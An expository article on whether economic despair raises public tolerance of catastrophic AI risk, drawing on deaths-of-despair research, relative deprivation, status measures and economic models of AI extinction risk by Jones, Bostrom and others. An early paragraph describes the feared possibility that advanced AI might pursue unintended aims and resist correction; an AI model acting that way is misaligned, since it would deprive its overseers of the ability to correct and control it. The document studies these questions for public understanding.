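# Economic despair and public tolerance for catastrophic technological risk

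## What economic despair is and what tolerating a catastrophic risk means

Economic despair is lasting hardship or decline combined with the expectation that things will not improve. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity, including extinction. Economists and public health researchers study despair, while a mostly separate group of scholars studies catastrophic risk. Both subjects bear on whether people who expect little from the future are more willing to tolerate a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

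Advanced AI has made the question practical, because governments that want to slow or restrict dangerous AI systems need public backing. Polls suggest that they have it. But according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), respondents rank the issue low among public concerns, and elites and institutions shape policy on low-priority issues more than voters do. Public support could be even weaker if a large group feels it has nothing to lose. A low ranking doesn't prove despair, however, since a parent who cannot pay the rent may rank AI last and still be frightened of it.

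The fear centres on artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task, which the leading AI companies are trying to build. Such a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and might resist correction, or people might use it to make weapons capable of mass killing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, believe it could end humanity. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

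### Despair

The best-known work on economic despair is about deaths. In *The Great Divide*, the Princeton economists Case and Deaton (2021) trace it to their 2015 paper, which found that mortality was rising among white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54. Between 1999 and 2013, deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease in this group rose by 37 per 100,000, and deaths from all causes rose by 34. Anne Case called deaths from these three causes "deaths of despair". Most of the people who die from them lack a four-year college degree. Among white non-Hispanic adults without one, the suicide rate rose from 17.6 per 100,000 in 1992 to 31.1 in 2019, while among graduates it hardly changed.

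Case and Deaton begin their explanation with the disappearance of good jobs, meaning jobs that offer belonging, purpose and a chance to advance as well as a wage. Marriage and churchgoing also declined, and social respect declined with them. In *People Feel That Their Ability to Contribute to Society Has Been Terribly Thwarted*, a 2022 interview with Sara Frueh, Case put more emphasis on people's sense that they could no longer contribute anything useful than on poverty or inequality as such. On this account, two households with the same income can differ greatly in despair.

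Researchers dispute how much of the rise in deaths despair explains. Critics such as the economist Christopher Ruhm see little more than an opioid epidemic that drug companies started and street dealers continued. Case and Deaton largely agree about the supply of drugs but argue that pain and despair created a baseline demand for them. More recent overdose figures are a reason for caution about using deaths to measure despair. Stobbe (2026), in *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025*, reported about 70,000 overdose deaths for that year, about 14 percent fewer than the year before and the third annual fall in a row. Peter Reuter and colleagues, whose work Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) describes, attribute the decline to a fentanyl shortage. They suggest Chinese controls on the ingredients may have caused it, though their evidence about China's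 role is thin. If they are right about the shortage, deaths can fall sharply without any fall in despair.

There is also no agreed way to measure despair directly. It is not a diagnosis, and national surveys do not ask about it. Science News' *'Deaths of despair' are rising. It's time to define despair* describes how the psychologist William Copeland and his team tried to measure it with a scale of seven indicators: hopelessness, low self-esteem, feeling unloved, frequent worry, loneliness, helplessness and self-pity. They applied the scale to interviews with 1,266 people from mostly rural parts of North Carolina. At ages 25 to 30, higher scores were associated with suicidal thoughts and illicit drug use, whether or not the person was depressed. They were not associated with alcohol abuse, which casts some doubt on the idea that one state of mind lies behind deaths from suicide, drugs and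 alcohol.

*Despair is Not Hopelessness* (Hortal and Kwong, 2026) uses "despair" more narrowly, for someone like the job-seeker who keeps applying after many rejections, and who still wants work and thinks it possible but can't feel positive about the chances. A job-seeker who wants work but is convinced that none exists for someone like them is hopeless, and so, in a different way, is a person who no longer cares about having a job. Economic despair in the broad sense can cover all of these people, but their attitudes to risk may differ a good deal. Someone who wants a better life and sees no ordinary way to get it has a motive to gamble, while someone who has stopped wanting anything has no such motive and little reason to object when others gamble.

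### Grievance, relative deprivation and status loss

Grievance is the belief that others have treated oneself or one's group unjustly, so a person can be poor without having a grievance. It usually has a target, such as an employer, a government or an industry. Social psychologists have mostly studied it as relative deprivation, which is resentment at having less than one feels entitled to, judged against other people or one's own past. In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux gave the example of a 5 percent raise, which is welcome until one learns that a colleague got 10 percent.

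The idea of relative deprivation comes from Samuel Stouffer's surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Airmen were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, although airmen were promoted much faster. Stouffer explained this by saying that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted. He inferred this comparison afterwards and never measured it. In *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues blame that omission for the hundreds of conflicting measures that followed. They define a person as relatively deprived only if the person makes a comparison, judges the shortfall undeserved and feels angry about it. Someone who thinks a disadvantage is fair is not deprived in this sense, however large it is. Across 210 studies with 186,073 respondents, they found that relative deprivation was more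 strongly linked with attitudes and behaviour when researchers had asked about feelings as well as the size of the gap.

It also matters whether people feel deprived as individuals or as members of a group. The sociologist W. G. Runciman separated personal deprivation, which tends to go with poor health and individual conduct, from group deprivation, which tends to go with protest and prejudice. *The haves and the have-nots* (Lilly, Sibley and Osborne, 2025) tracked both in 75,073 New Zealand adults from 2011 to 2023, measuring their frustration with their own earnings and with those of their ethnic group. About nine in ten people were in a contented class. Among the other 9.5 percent, personal deprivation started at a moderate level and fell, while group deprivation started high and rose. Opinions on national AI policy are probably closer to protest than to private conduct, so a survey that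 asked only about respondents' own finances could miss a link between group deprivation and those opinions.

Despair can even reduce a person's sense of relative deprivation. According to *Relative Deprivation*, Runciman held that people feel deprived only if they believe they could realistically obtain what they lack. People deep in despair may have given up that belief. If so, the most resentful members of a society and the most despairing ones only partly overlap.

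Status loss is a person's sense that they or their group have fallen in social standing, whatever has happened to their income. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, define subjective social status as the respect or esteem people believe they receive within the social order. Pay, schooling and occupation affect it, as do prevailing ideas about what deserves honour. Working men have often taken pride in being hard workers, but Gidron and Hall suggest that hard work now earns less esteem relative to skill and enterprise. Because status is also a ranking, a man's place may seem to drop when other groups rise, even if his wage has not changed.

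### Measuring income, insecurity and felt status

Surveys measure income and economic insecurity with separate questions. To measure insecurity, the British Election Study asks people how likely they are to be out of a job and looking for work within 12 months. *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (Tarik Abou-Chadi, Equitable Growth, 2025) instead uses the unemployment rate among people of the same occupation, age group and gender as the respondent.

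Researchers usually measure felt status with a ladder. On the MacArthur scale, described in SPARQtools' *MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Adult Version* (2022), respondents see a drawing of a ladder with ten rungs and mark the one where they stand, for a score from 1 at the bottom to 10 at the top. The top represents the people with the most money, the most education and the best jobs. Respondents mark their standing in their community on a second ladder.

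The three measures can diverge. Abou-Chadi found that voting for far-right parties in Europe was associated with the risk of unemployment but not with actual unemployment, and that a partner's insecure job mattered even to people whose own jobs were fairly safe. Arceneaux observes that people who feel they are losing status may be well off in absolute terms.

How far people's felt status departs from their circumstances is harder to establish. Income, education and occupational class together explain only about a quarter of the variation in answers to another ten-point scale, which the International Social Survey Programme has long used. Some political scientists have taken this as a sign that the scale measures social respect. Anderson (2025) doubts this in *An Unreliable Ladder*. Unlike the MacArthur ladder, the question does not define "top" and "bottom", and most of the people he interviewed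 about it thought of economic resources. When American respondents answered it twice, two to four years apart, their answers correlated at only 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.68 for a question on social class. Much of the unexplained variation may therefore be noise.

Anderson also found that a quarter of British respondents chose "don't know" when the survey offered it. He estimated that rate at 44 percent for a working-class woman in her thirties with basic school qualifications and 11 percent for a man in his sixties with a degree and a lower professional or managerial job. A study of despair that relied on this scale would miss many of the people whose answers matter most.

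### Four attitudes behind one answer

Tolerance is as easy to mismeasure as despair. Suppose a pollster asks four people about AI policy and all of them reply, "do not slow AI down".

Risk perception is how likely and how severe a person thinks a danger is, and risk tolerance is how much of that perceived danger they will accept. A retired electrician who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction has low risk perception, but we can't tell from this how much danger he would accept. A man of fifty who has not worked since his factory closed supposes that the scientists may be right, but he is indifferent and gives the danger no weight. A woman whose daughter has an incurable disease puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty and would accept that risk for the sake of a cure, which makes her the clearest case of risk tolerance. A young man who has lost two jobs hopes that AI will bring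 down the banks and the government. He wants the disruption, though he may not have pictured his own death as part of it.

Let *p* be the probability a person assigns to catastrophe if nobody slows AI down, *L* the loss they would count if it happened, and *B* the benefit they expect from going ahead. A person who weighed these up would oppose slowing AI when *B* > *p* × *L*. The electrician's *p* is close to zero. The unemployed man treats *L* as zero, so he would oppose slowing AI for even the slightest benefit. For the mother, *p* and *L* are both substantial, but *B* is greater than their product. The young man's *L* is negative, because he counts the damage as a gain. New evidence that AI was more dangerous would raise *p*. This might change the electrician's mind or the mother's, but it would not change the unemployed man's, and it could make the young man keener to go ahead.

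Real answers hide similar differences. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collects people's reasons for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement. Several objected only to the comparison with war and pandemics, which they considered worse, and the researchers note that such people might still support action on AI. Other answers may not reflect a settled attitude. A journalist at The Argument, discussing the magazine's own polling, described public opinion on AI as still forming.

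People who aren't in hardship can also be at ease with catastrophe. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* quotes Richard Sutton, a successful AI researcher and a pioneer of training systems by reward, arguing that "we should not resist succession" by machines.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that economic despair makes people more likely to accept a catastrophic risk from AI, to be indifferent to it or to want the upheaval. People who expect little from life may count *L* as small, so that a dangerous gamble with some chance of improvement looks worthwhile. People who have fallen below their reference point, the income or standing from which they measure gains and losses, may take risks to get back to it that they would otherwise refuse. Some may want disorder for its own sake or for what they could gain from it, which Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux measure with their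 Need for Chaos scale. And people who believe the world is ending anyway may see little point in removing one danger among many.

The rival hypothesis is that hardship makes people more afraid. Someone without savings has little to fall back on if AI takes their job, and someone whom institutions have failed has less reason to believe a company's assurances about safety. Abou-Chadi's essay for Equitable Growth offers some support by analogy, since it describes voters who feel that their position is under threat and are driven by the thought of losing what they still have. The phrase "nothing to lose" is also questionable. Hardship takes away money, security and respect, but a catastrophe would also take people's lives and their children's lives, which the poor do not obviously value less.

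Both hypotheses could be true of the same person. Hardship might raise *p* by making the danger seem more likely, and lower *L* by making the future seem less worth protecting. Poorer respondents would then report more worry about AI in polls, but might be no more willing to slow it down. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would have to measure risk perception and risk tolerance in the same people, along with their income, insecurity and felt status. The studies of deaths, deprivation and status were not about AI, so they can support either hypothesis only by analogy.

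## When having little to lose makes a catastrophic gamble look worthwhile

The simplest way hardship could make people tolerate risk is by leaving them with so little to lose that a dangerous gamble looks worthwhile. Economists have modeled this choice for AI catastrophe itself, and can quantify it once they assume how much people value being alive and how much they value extra income. But they are deducing what people with certain preferences ought to accept, so the results aren't evidence of what people actually accept.

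### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models an AI that makes everyone richer each year but may also kill everyone, and asks how long a society should keep using it.

Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption per person and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−*δT*). For simplicity, Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors enjoy their new consumption forever. Let *u(c)* be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year with consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. The society then picks the *T* that maximizes e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

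One more year of AI use costs *δ* × *u(c)*, a small chance of losing everything that life is worth. It brings *g* × *c* × *u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the well-being from one extra unit of consumption. The society should therefore continue as long as

*v(c)* = *u(c)* / (*u′(c)* × *c*) < *g*/*δ*.

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In American estimates, the value of a statistical life is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets *v* at 6 for the average American today.

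He then supposes that AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, a deliberately generous assumption, and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, a figure he describes as made up. That makes *g*/*δ* equal to 10. Since *v* starts at 6, the society begins using the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. When *v* reaches 10, the society should stop using the AI.

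How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is 1 for today's average. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years, during which the society runs a one-in-three risk of extinction.

Economists often assume that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast it falls with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*, which is 1 for log utility. When *γ* is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57 percent. The society stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4 percent risk. In this case utility cannot exceed 7, and the average American is already at 6, so even unlimited wealth could add little.

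The result also depends on how dangerous the AI is. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility.

### The same gamble for a poorer person

In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones notes that people in poor countries and people on low incomes in the United States should be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who is poor.

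His formulas can be used to calculate how much more risk they should accept, though he does not give a figure himself. The table below extends his model. Its results for the average American match those in his paper, and the rest are new. It assumes that people have the same preferences and differ only in how much they consume at the start. Each percentage is the total risk of extinction the person would accept before wanting to stop.

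| Starting consumption | Utility | *v* at the start | 10% growth, 1% yearly risk | 10% growth, 2% yearly risk | 2% growth, 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | log | 6.0 | 33% | refuses | refuses |
| US average | *γ* = 2 | 6.0 | 4% | refuses | refuses |
| Half the average | log | 5.3 | 37% | refuses | refuses |
| Half the average | *γ* = 2 | 2.5 | 11% | 10% | refuses |
| A quarter of the average | log | 4.6 | 42% | 7% | refuses |
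| A quarter of the average | *γ* = 2 | 0.75 | 17% | 22% | 24% |

With log utility, someone who lives on $10,000 a year, a quarter of the average, would accept a risk of 42 percent if their income grew as fast as everyone else's. The average American would accept 33 percent. With *γ* at 2, the poorer person would accept 17 percent and the average American 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the average American would refuse to start, while the poorer person would go ahead. On these assumptions, hardship could lead people to disagree about whether to build the technology.

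Being poor makes the gamble more attractive only to someone who expects to gain from the growth. The analysis so far assumes that the poorer person shares fully in it, but a warehouse worker who expects AI to take their job has little reason to assume so. The last column of the table shows the case where this worker's income would grow by only 2 percent a year while the danger stays the same. The ratio *g*/*δ* drops to 2. With log utility, *v* is already 4.6, so the worker would refuse the gamble at once.

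With *γ* at 2, however, the worker would still accept a risk of 24 percent, more than the 17 percent they would accept for much faster growth. This is because they stop once they reach a certain level of consumption, which takes 27 years at 2 percent growth a year, and the risk accumulates throughout. Someone on half the average would refuse the same offer.

The worker's *v* starts at 0.75, which is a good reason to distrust the 24 percent. Jones, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, points out that *v* should arguably never be less than 1, because people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. When *γ* is 2, the formula puts *v* below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year, and makes life worse than death below about $5,700. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones fitted the curve to the average American, and it gives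 absurd results for the very poor. The log version has less of this problem, since it makes life worse than death only below about $100 a year.

So the model gives some support to the little-to-lose argument, but the size of the effect depends on the curve, and the effect mostly disappears if people have no share in the gains. Governments could provide that share through transfers. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that AI displaces and finds that, if output grows enormously, even wasteful transfers would leave them much better off than before. Displaced workers would still have to believe that a government would make the transfers.

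### When the prize is a longer life

AI might bring longer lives as well as more money. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. With *γ* at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halved death rates, so that people could expect to live to 200, the acceptable risk would be 29 percent. Extra consumption matters less to people the more they already have, whereas in the model a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

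This matters for hardship because poor people tend to die younger. It also suggests that the sick might accept more risk than the poor would.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about human extinction, bases his argument on the chance of longer life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who faces a small risk of death every day that adds up over time. Surgery may kill the patient but may also give them many healthy years. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, presents a similar choice, because about 170,000 people already die every day and the technology might cure what kills them.

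In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of disaster. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

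Bostrom has said that the figure shows only that, on these assumptions, people would live longer on average, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The simple model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. His later models allow for waiting while researchers make the AI safer, and for people valuing an extra decade less when they already have centuries ahead of them. He observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Many of these models favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

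### Why the worst off might want an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. His main reasons are that their present lives are worse, so they have less to lose, and that many of them have less time to wait.

We can use his formula for the quality of life to check how much the first reason matters. Suppose that life after a successful launch scores 1, and that two people with 40 years left rate their present lives at 0.8 and 0.4. If the launch would give them 1,400 years, the first person gains on average at any risk below 97.7 percent and the second at any risk below 98.9 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limits are 47 percent and 73 percent. A miserable life therefore raises the limit a good deal when the expected benefits are modest, but very little when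 people expect something close to immortality.

The number of years people have left matters more. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 percent today and falls by a twentieth of its value each year as safety research advances. The formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that someone with 40 years left should want to wait almost nine years, until the risk is down to 32 percent. Someone with 20 years left should want to wait about six months and accept a risk of 49 percent. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though populations in poor countries are younger.

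He then applies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. He thinks the worst off would gain from an earlier launch, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best date for everyone earlier, which means taking the risk sooner.

Bostrom's argument is about people's interests, and he acknowledges that their stated preferences may differ. An old man may want a later launch because he loves his grandchild, and a poor woman may doubt that life after the launch would be any good for her. His model doesn't show that people in hardship want an earlier launch.

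A study cited in Bostrom's own paper suggests that people in bad circumstances may have more to lose than others suppose. More than two-thirds of the hospital patients in the study, who were aged 80 and over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. In terms of the formula, they rated a year in their present state at eleven-twelfths of a healthy one or better. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how unwilling they were to give up time. Bostrom cites the study to argue that long lives stay valuable. It is only indirect evidence about economic despair, because the patients were ill rather than poor and were not thinking about extinction.

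### The critics and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out most of what people care about. It considers only people alive today, and it measures their well-being while largely ignoring their preferences. Haggstrom asks what the average person would say if offered a thousand-year life in return for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He expects most people would reject the question outright and would not accept even a 1 percent chance. He is guessing about their preferences, but Bostrom's model does not measure them either. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a step.

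Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom, answering similar complaints online, said he would not endorse the focus on existing people as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be one part of a sound view and is worth working out on its own. He conceded that people might quote the paper in the way the critics fear. On preferences, he answered that a patient can benefit from an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision.

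Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of disaster to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse in the simple model than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children and carry on what people value. Anyone who cares about the future at all should therefore think the gamble is worse.

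Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even when the expected deaths are equal. He added that the certain killing would create very unequal outcomes between the survivors and the dead, which some people object to in itself. These distinctions are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out, and they do not explain why average lifespan should decide the question when the risk is extinction.

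Critics also doubt that the powerful would share the longer life that Bostrom's model gives everyone if things go well. Some fear that people without power could end up in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. A successful launch could then be worth much less to the poor than Bostrom assumes, just as the gamble in Jones's model loses its appeal for a worker who gets little of the growth. Another criticism is that Bostrom gives too little weight to the chance that ordinary medical research will extend lives without superintelligence. He accepts that such a breakthrough would favour waiting longer.

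### Why other economists find so little risk acceptable

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) use a model much like Jones's but reach a far more cautious answer. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity as a whole. They assume that advanced AI would raise annual growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent, and set risk aversion at 1.5, between Jones's two main cases. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent.

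Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger, using log utility, the assumption that made Jones's society so willing to gamble. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If the risks were only a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent each year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

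Log utility can justify both taking a large gamble and paying a large amount to avoid it. The planner might accept a considerable risk if there were no other way to get the growth, but still pay a great deal to get the same growth safely. The same could be true of a poor person, so their willingness to take the gamble would not show that they thought safety was a waste of money.

Growiec and Prettner do not model poor people separately, but if we repeat their calculation for someone with a quarter of today's average consumption, that person would accept a risk of about 0.56 percent. This is twice the planner's figure but still tiny, whereas in Jones's model with *γ* at 2, the same level of poverty raised the accepted risk from 4 percent to 17 percent.

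Much of the difference comes from where the models place the point at which life is worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner set it at a subsistence minimum, and their published figures imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times higher. In their model, almost everyone is therefore close to the greatest possible well-being, so the poor have nearly as much to lose as the rich. If the minimum were a fiftieth of today's average, then under the same formula the average person would accept a risk of about 9 percent and the poorer person about 18 percent. The little-to-lose argument thus depends heavily on how bad a life must be before it stops being worth living, which cannot be determined from income figures.

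Willingness to pay is also a poor guide to how much people in hardship value safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the usual American figure of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000. In his simulations, the best level of spending on reducing AI risk averages 8.1 percent of national income, even if people care only about themselves. Someone living on $10,000 a year could not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk. By Jones's log formula, a year of life is worth about $46,000 to this person and $240,000 to the average American, a roughly fivefold gap that exists mostly because the poorer person has a quarter of the money.

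### What the calculations leave out

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that accounting for this would lower the risk they accept.

People who see extinction as worse usually do so because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Jones finds that if AI makes people richer without extending their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight. If AI does extend lives, the result can reverse, because later generations would live longer too. In one such case, he finds risks of up to about 90 percent acceptable. Bostrom leaves future generations out, but even a modest concern for them would change his results. In the example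 above, someone with 40 years left waits almost nine years and accepts a 32 percent risk. If that person would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 percent.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that having children gives people a partial hedge against their own death, since something of them carries on, and that extinction removes this hedge. A father's willingness to take a dangerous mining job to feed his family tells us little about whether he would accept a danger that could kill them too. The paper also finds that the threat of extinction has an opposing effect, making people more impatient and so less inclined to invest in preventing it.

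Bostrom considers family ties and expects their effects roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. That may be true of the timing across a whole population, but family ties can still reverse a poor parent's own decision. The person described earlier, who has $10,000 a year and log utility and expects a full share of the growth, would accept a 42 percent risk. If this person also cared that their children survive, whether or not they become rich, and gave this slightly more weight than their own life, their *v* would start at 10 instead of 4.6, and they would refuse the gamble from the beginning.

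## How losses and disappointed expectations change people's appetite for risk

In the models of Jones and Bostrom, people compare a gamble with what they have now. Psychologists have found that people also compare it with what they used to have or expected to have, and that they often take more risks when they have less than that. An engineer whose pay has dropped from $90,000 to $60,000 might therefore gamble more readily than a cleaner who has always earned $25,000, even though the engineer has more to lose.

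### Gambling to get back to the reference point

The idea comes from prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose between risks. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. A gain of *x* dollars has a value of *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, the second hundred dollars lost hurts slightly less than the first. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

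Suppose someone must either lose $50 for certain or take an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. The sure loss has a value of −70 to this person. The loss of $100 has a value of −129, and half of that is −65, so the person prefers to gamble. To avoid the sure loss, the same person would also accept up to about a 7 percent chance of losing $1,000. A risk-neutral person, who compares only average losses, would accept at most 5 percent.

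However, people also tend to treat small probabilities as if they were larger. Tversky and Kahneman estimate that people facing a loss give a probability *p* the weight

*w(p)* = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

A 2.5 percent chance then feels like about 7 percent, so the person in the example would accept a chance of only 2.5 percent. The table uses both formulas to show the highest chance of each larger loss that someone would accept to avoid losing $50 for certain.

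| Possible loss | Risk-neutral person | Value function alone | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| $200 | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 7% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

With both formulas applied, people facing a sure loss gamble more than a risk-neutral person would only if the worst outcome is less than about four times as bad as the sure loss. If it is worse than that, they are more cautious than a risk-neutral person. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the weighting formula fits best for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether, so the theory can't be used to predict which they would do with a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

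The figures come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between imaginary gambles on a computer. They favoured risk in 87 percent of their choices when the probability of a loss was at least 50 percent, but favoured caution in 80 percent when it was 10 percent or less. The typical student would pay only $42 to avoid a 50 percent chance of losing $100, an average loss of $50, but would pay $14 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4. None of the imaginary losses exceeded $400.

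Prospect theory explains why two people can respond differently to the same bet. Someone at their reference point refuses an even chance of winning or losing $100 because the loss would hurt too much. Someone who is already $100 down may accept, because a win would wipe out their loss. But if that person gets used to having $100 less, their reference point moves down and the bet loses its appeal.

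This makes it unclear how the theory applies to economic despair. A person who no longer expects anything better may have lowered their reference point and so have no loss to recover. Or they may still compare their life with the job they had fifteen years ago. Tversky and Kahneman have no formal theory of how people frame their choices, so they cannot say which is more likely. Their account applies most clearly to recent losses that people have not yet accepted.

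### Disappointed voters and risky politicians

Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini (2020), in *Economic Shocks and Populism*, apply this reasoning to elections. In their model, a voter's income stays at *θ* if a moderate politician wins and becomes *θ* − *z* + *η* if a populist wins, where *z* is the cost of less efficient government and *η* is a random shock that averages zero. Voters who cared only about average income would never choose the populist.

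But the voters in the model also suffer when their income is below a reference point, and each further dollar of shortfall adds less suffering. For someone far below that point, a good shock therefore helps more than an equally large bad one hurts, which may be enough to outweigh *z*. A voter close to the reference point has the most to fear from a bad shock, which would push them below it. The effect depends on the shortfall rather than on poverty itself, so a rich person who expected to be much richer may also want to gamble.

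Panunzi and colleagues tested the model with a German survey that followed the same people from 2008 to 2016. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks and their satisfaction with their household's income, each from 0 to 10. When people became extremely dissatisfied, with a score of 3 or below, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to rate their willingness to take risks at 9 or 10. They were also about 7 percentage points more likely to lean towards a populist party, a category that included the far right and the Pirate Party. Milder dissatisfaction did not increase extreme risk-taking, which fits the prediction that people near their reference point are cautious.

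The 7-point figure comes only from people whose leaning changed during the survey, and the effect across the whole sample was much smaller. Extreme dissatisfaction raised the probability of leaning populist by about half a percentage point, although only about 1 percent of respondents leaned that way. Actual losses mattered even less, as people whose income fell at least 26 percent below its recent average were only 0.2 points more likely to lean populist.

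There is also little sign that appetite for risk explains most of the link. When Panunzi and colleagues controlled for it, the association between extreme dissatisfaction and populism fell only from 6.6 to 5.9 points. A single survey question may measure risk appetite badly, but other explanations, such as anger at the government, could account for much of the association. Panunzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate causal effects.

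Voters who regard populists as a gamble seem to be right. In *The Political Implications of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini (2026) compared 27 periods of populist government in 18 countries with estimates of how those economies would otherwise have performed. Populist government reduced income per person by about 9 percent and made growth about 20 percent more volatile. This is serious harm, but a country can recover from it, so a vote for a populist is only weak evidence of how people would treat a risk of extinction.

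### The desperation threshold

Disappointment can make even a comfortable person take risks. In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) offer a separate explanation for risk-taking by people in absolute want, borrowed from research on how animals look for food. A small bird in winter has to eat enough by nightfall to survive until morning. If its usual food source would leave it short, it should try a riskier one, because otherwise it will starve.

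In De Courson and Nettle's model of human behaviour, people can work alone, cooperate with others or steal. Falling below a certain level of resources, which they call the desperation threshold, is disastrous. Under the model's standard settings, a thief gains 5 units two times out of three and loses 10 units the rest of the time, so stealing gains nothing on average.

Someone 3 units below the threshold will stay there if they work alone. If they steal, they have a two-in-three chance of getting above it. Being caught would leave them 13 units below, but the penalty for being under the threshold is the same at any depth, so they have little reason to care. For the same reason, doubling the punishment hardly changes who should steal.

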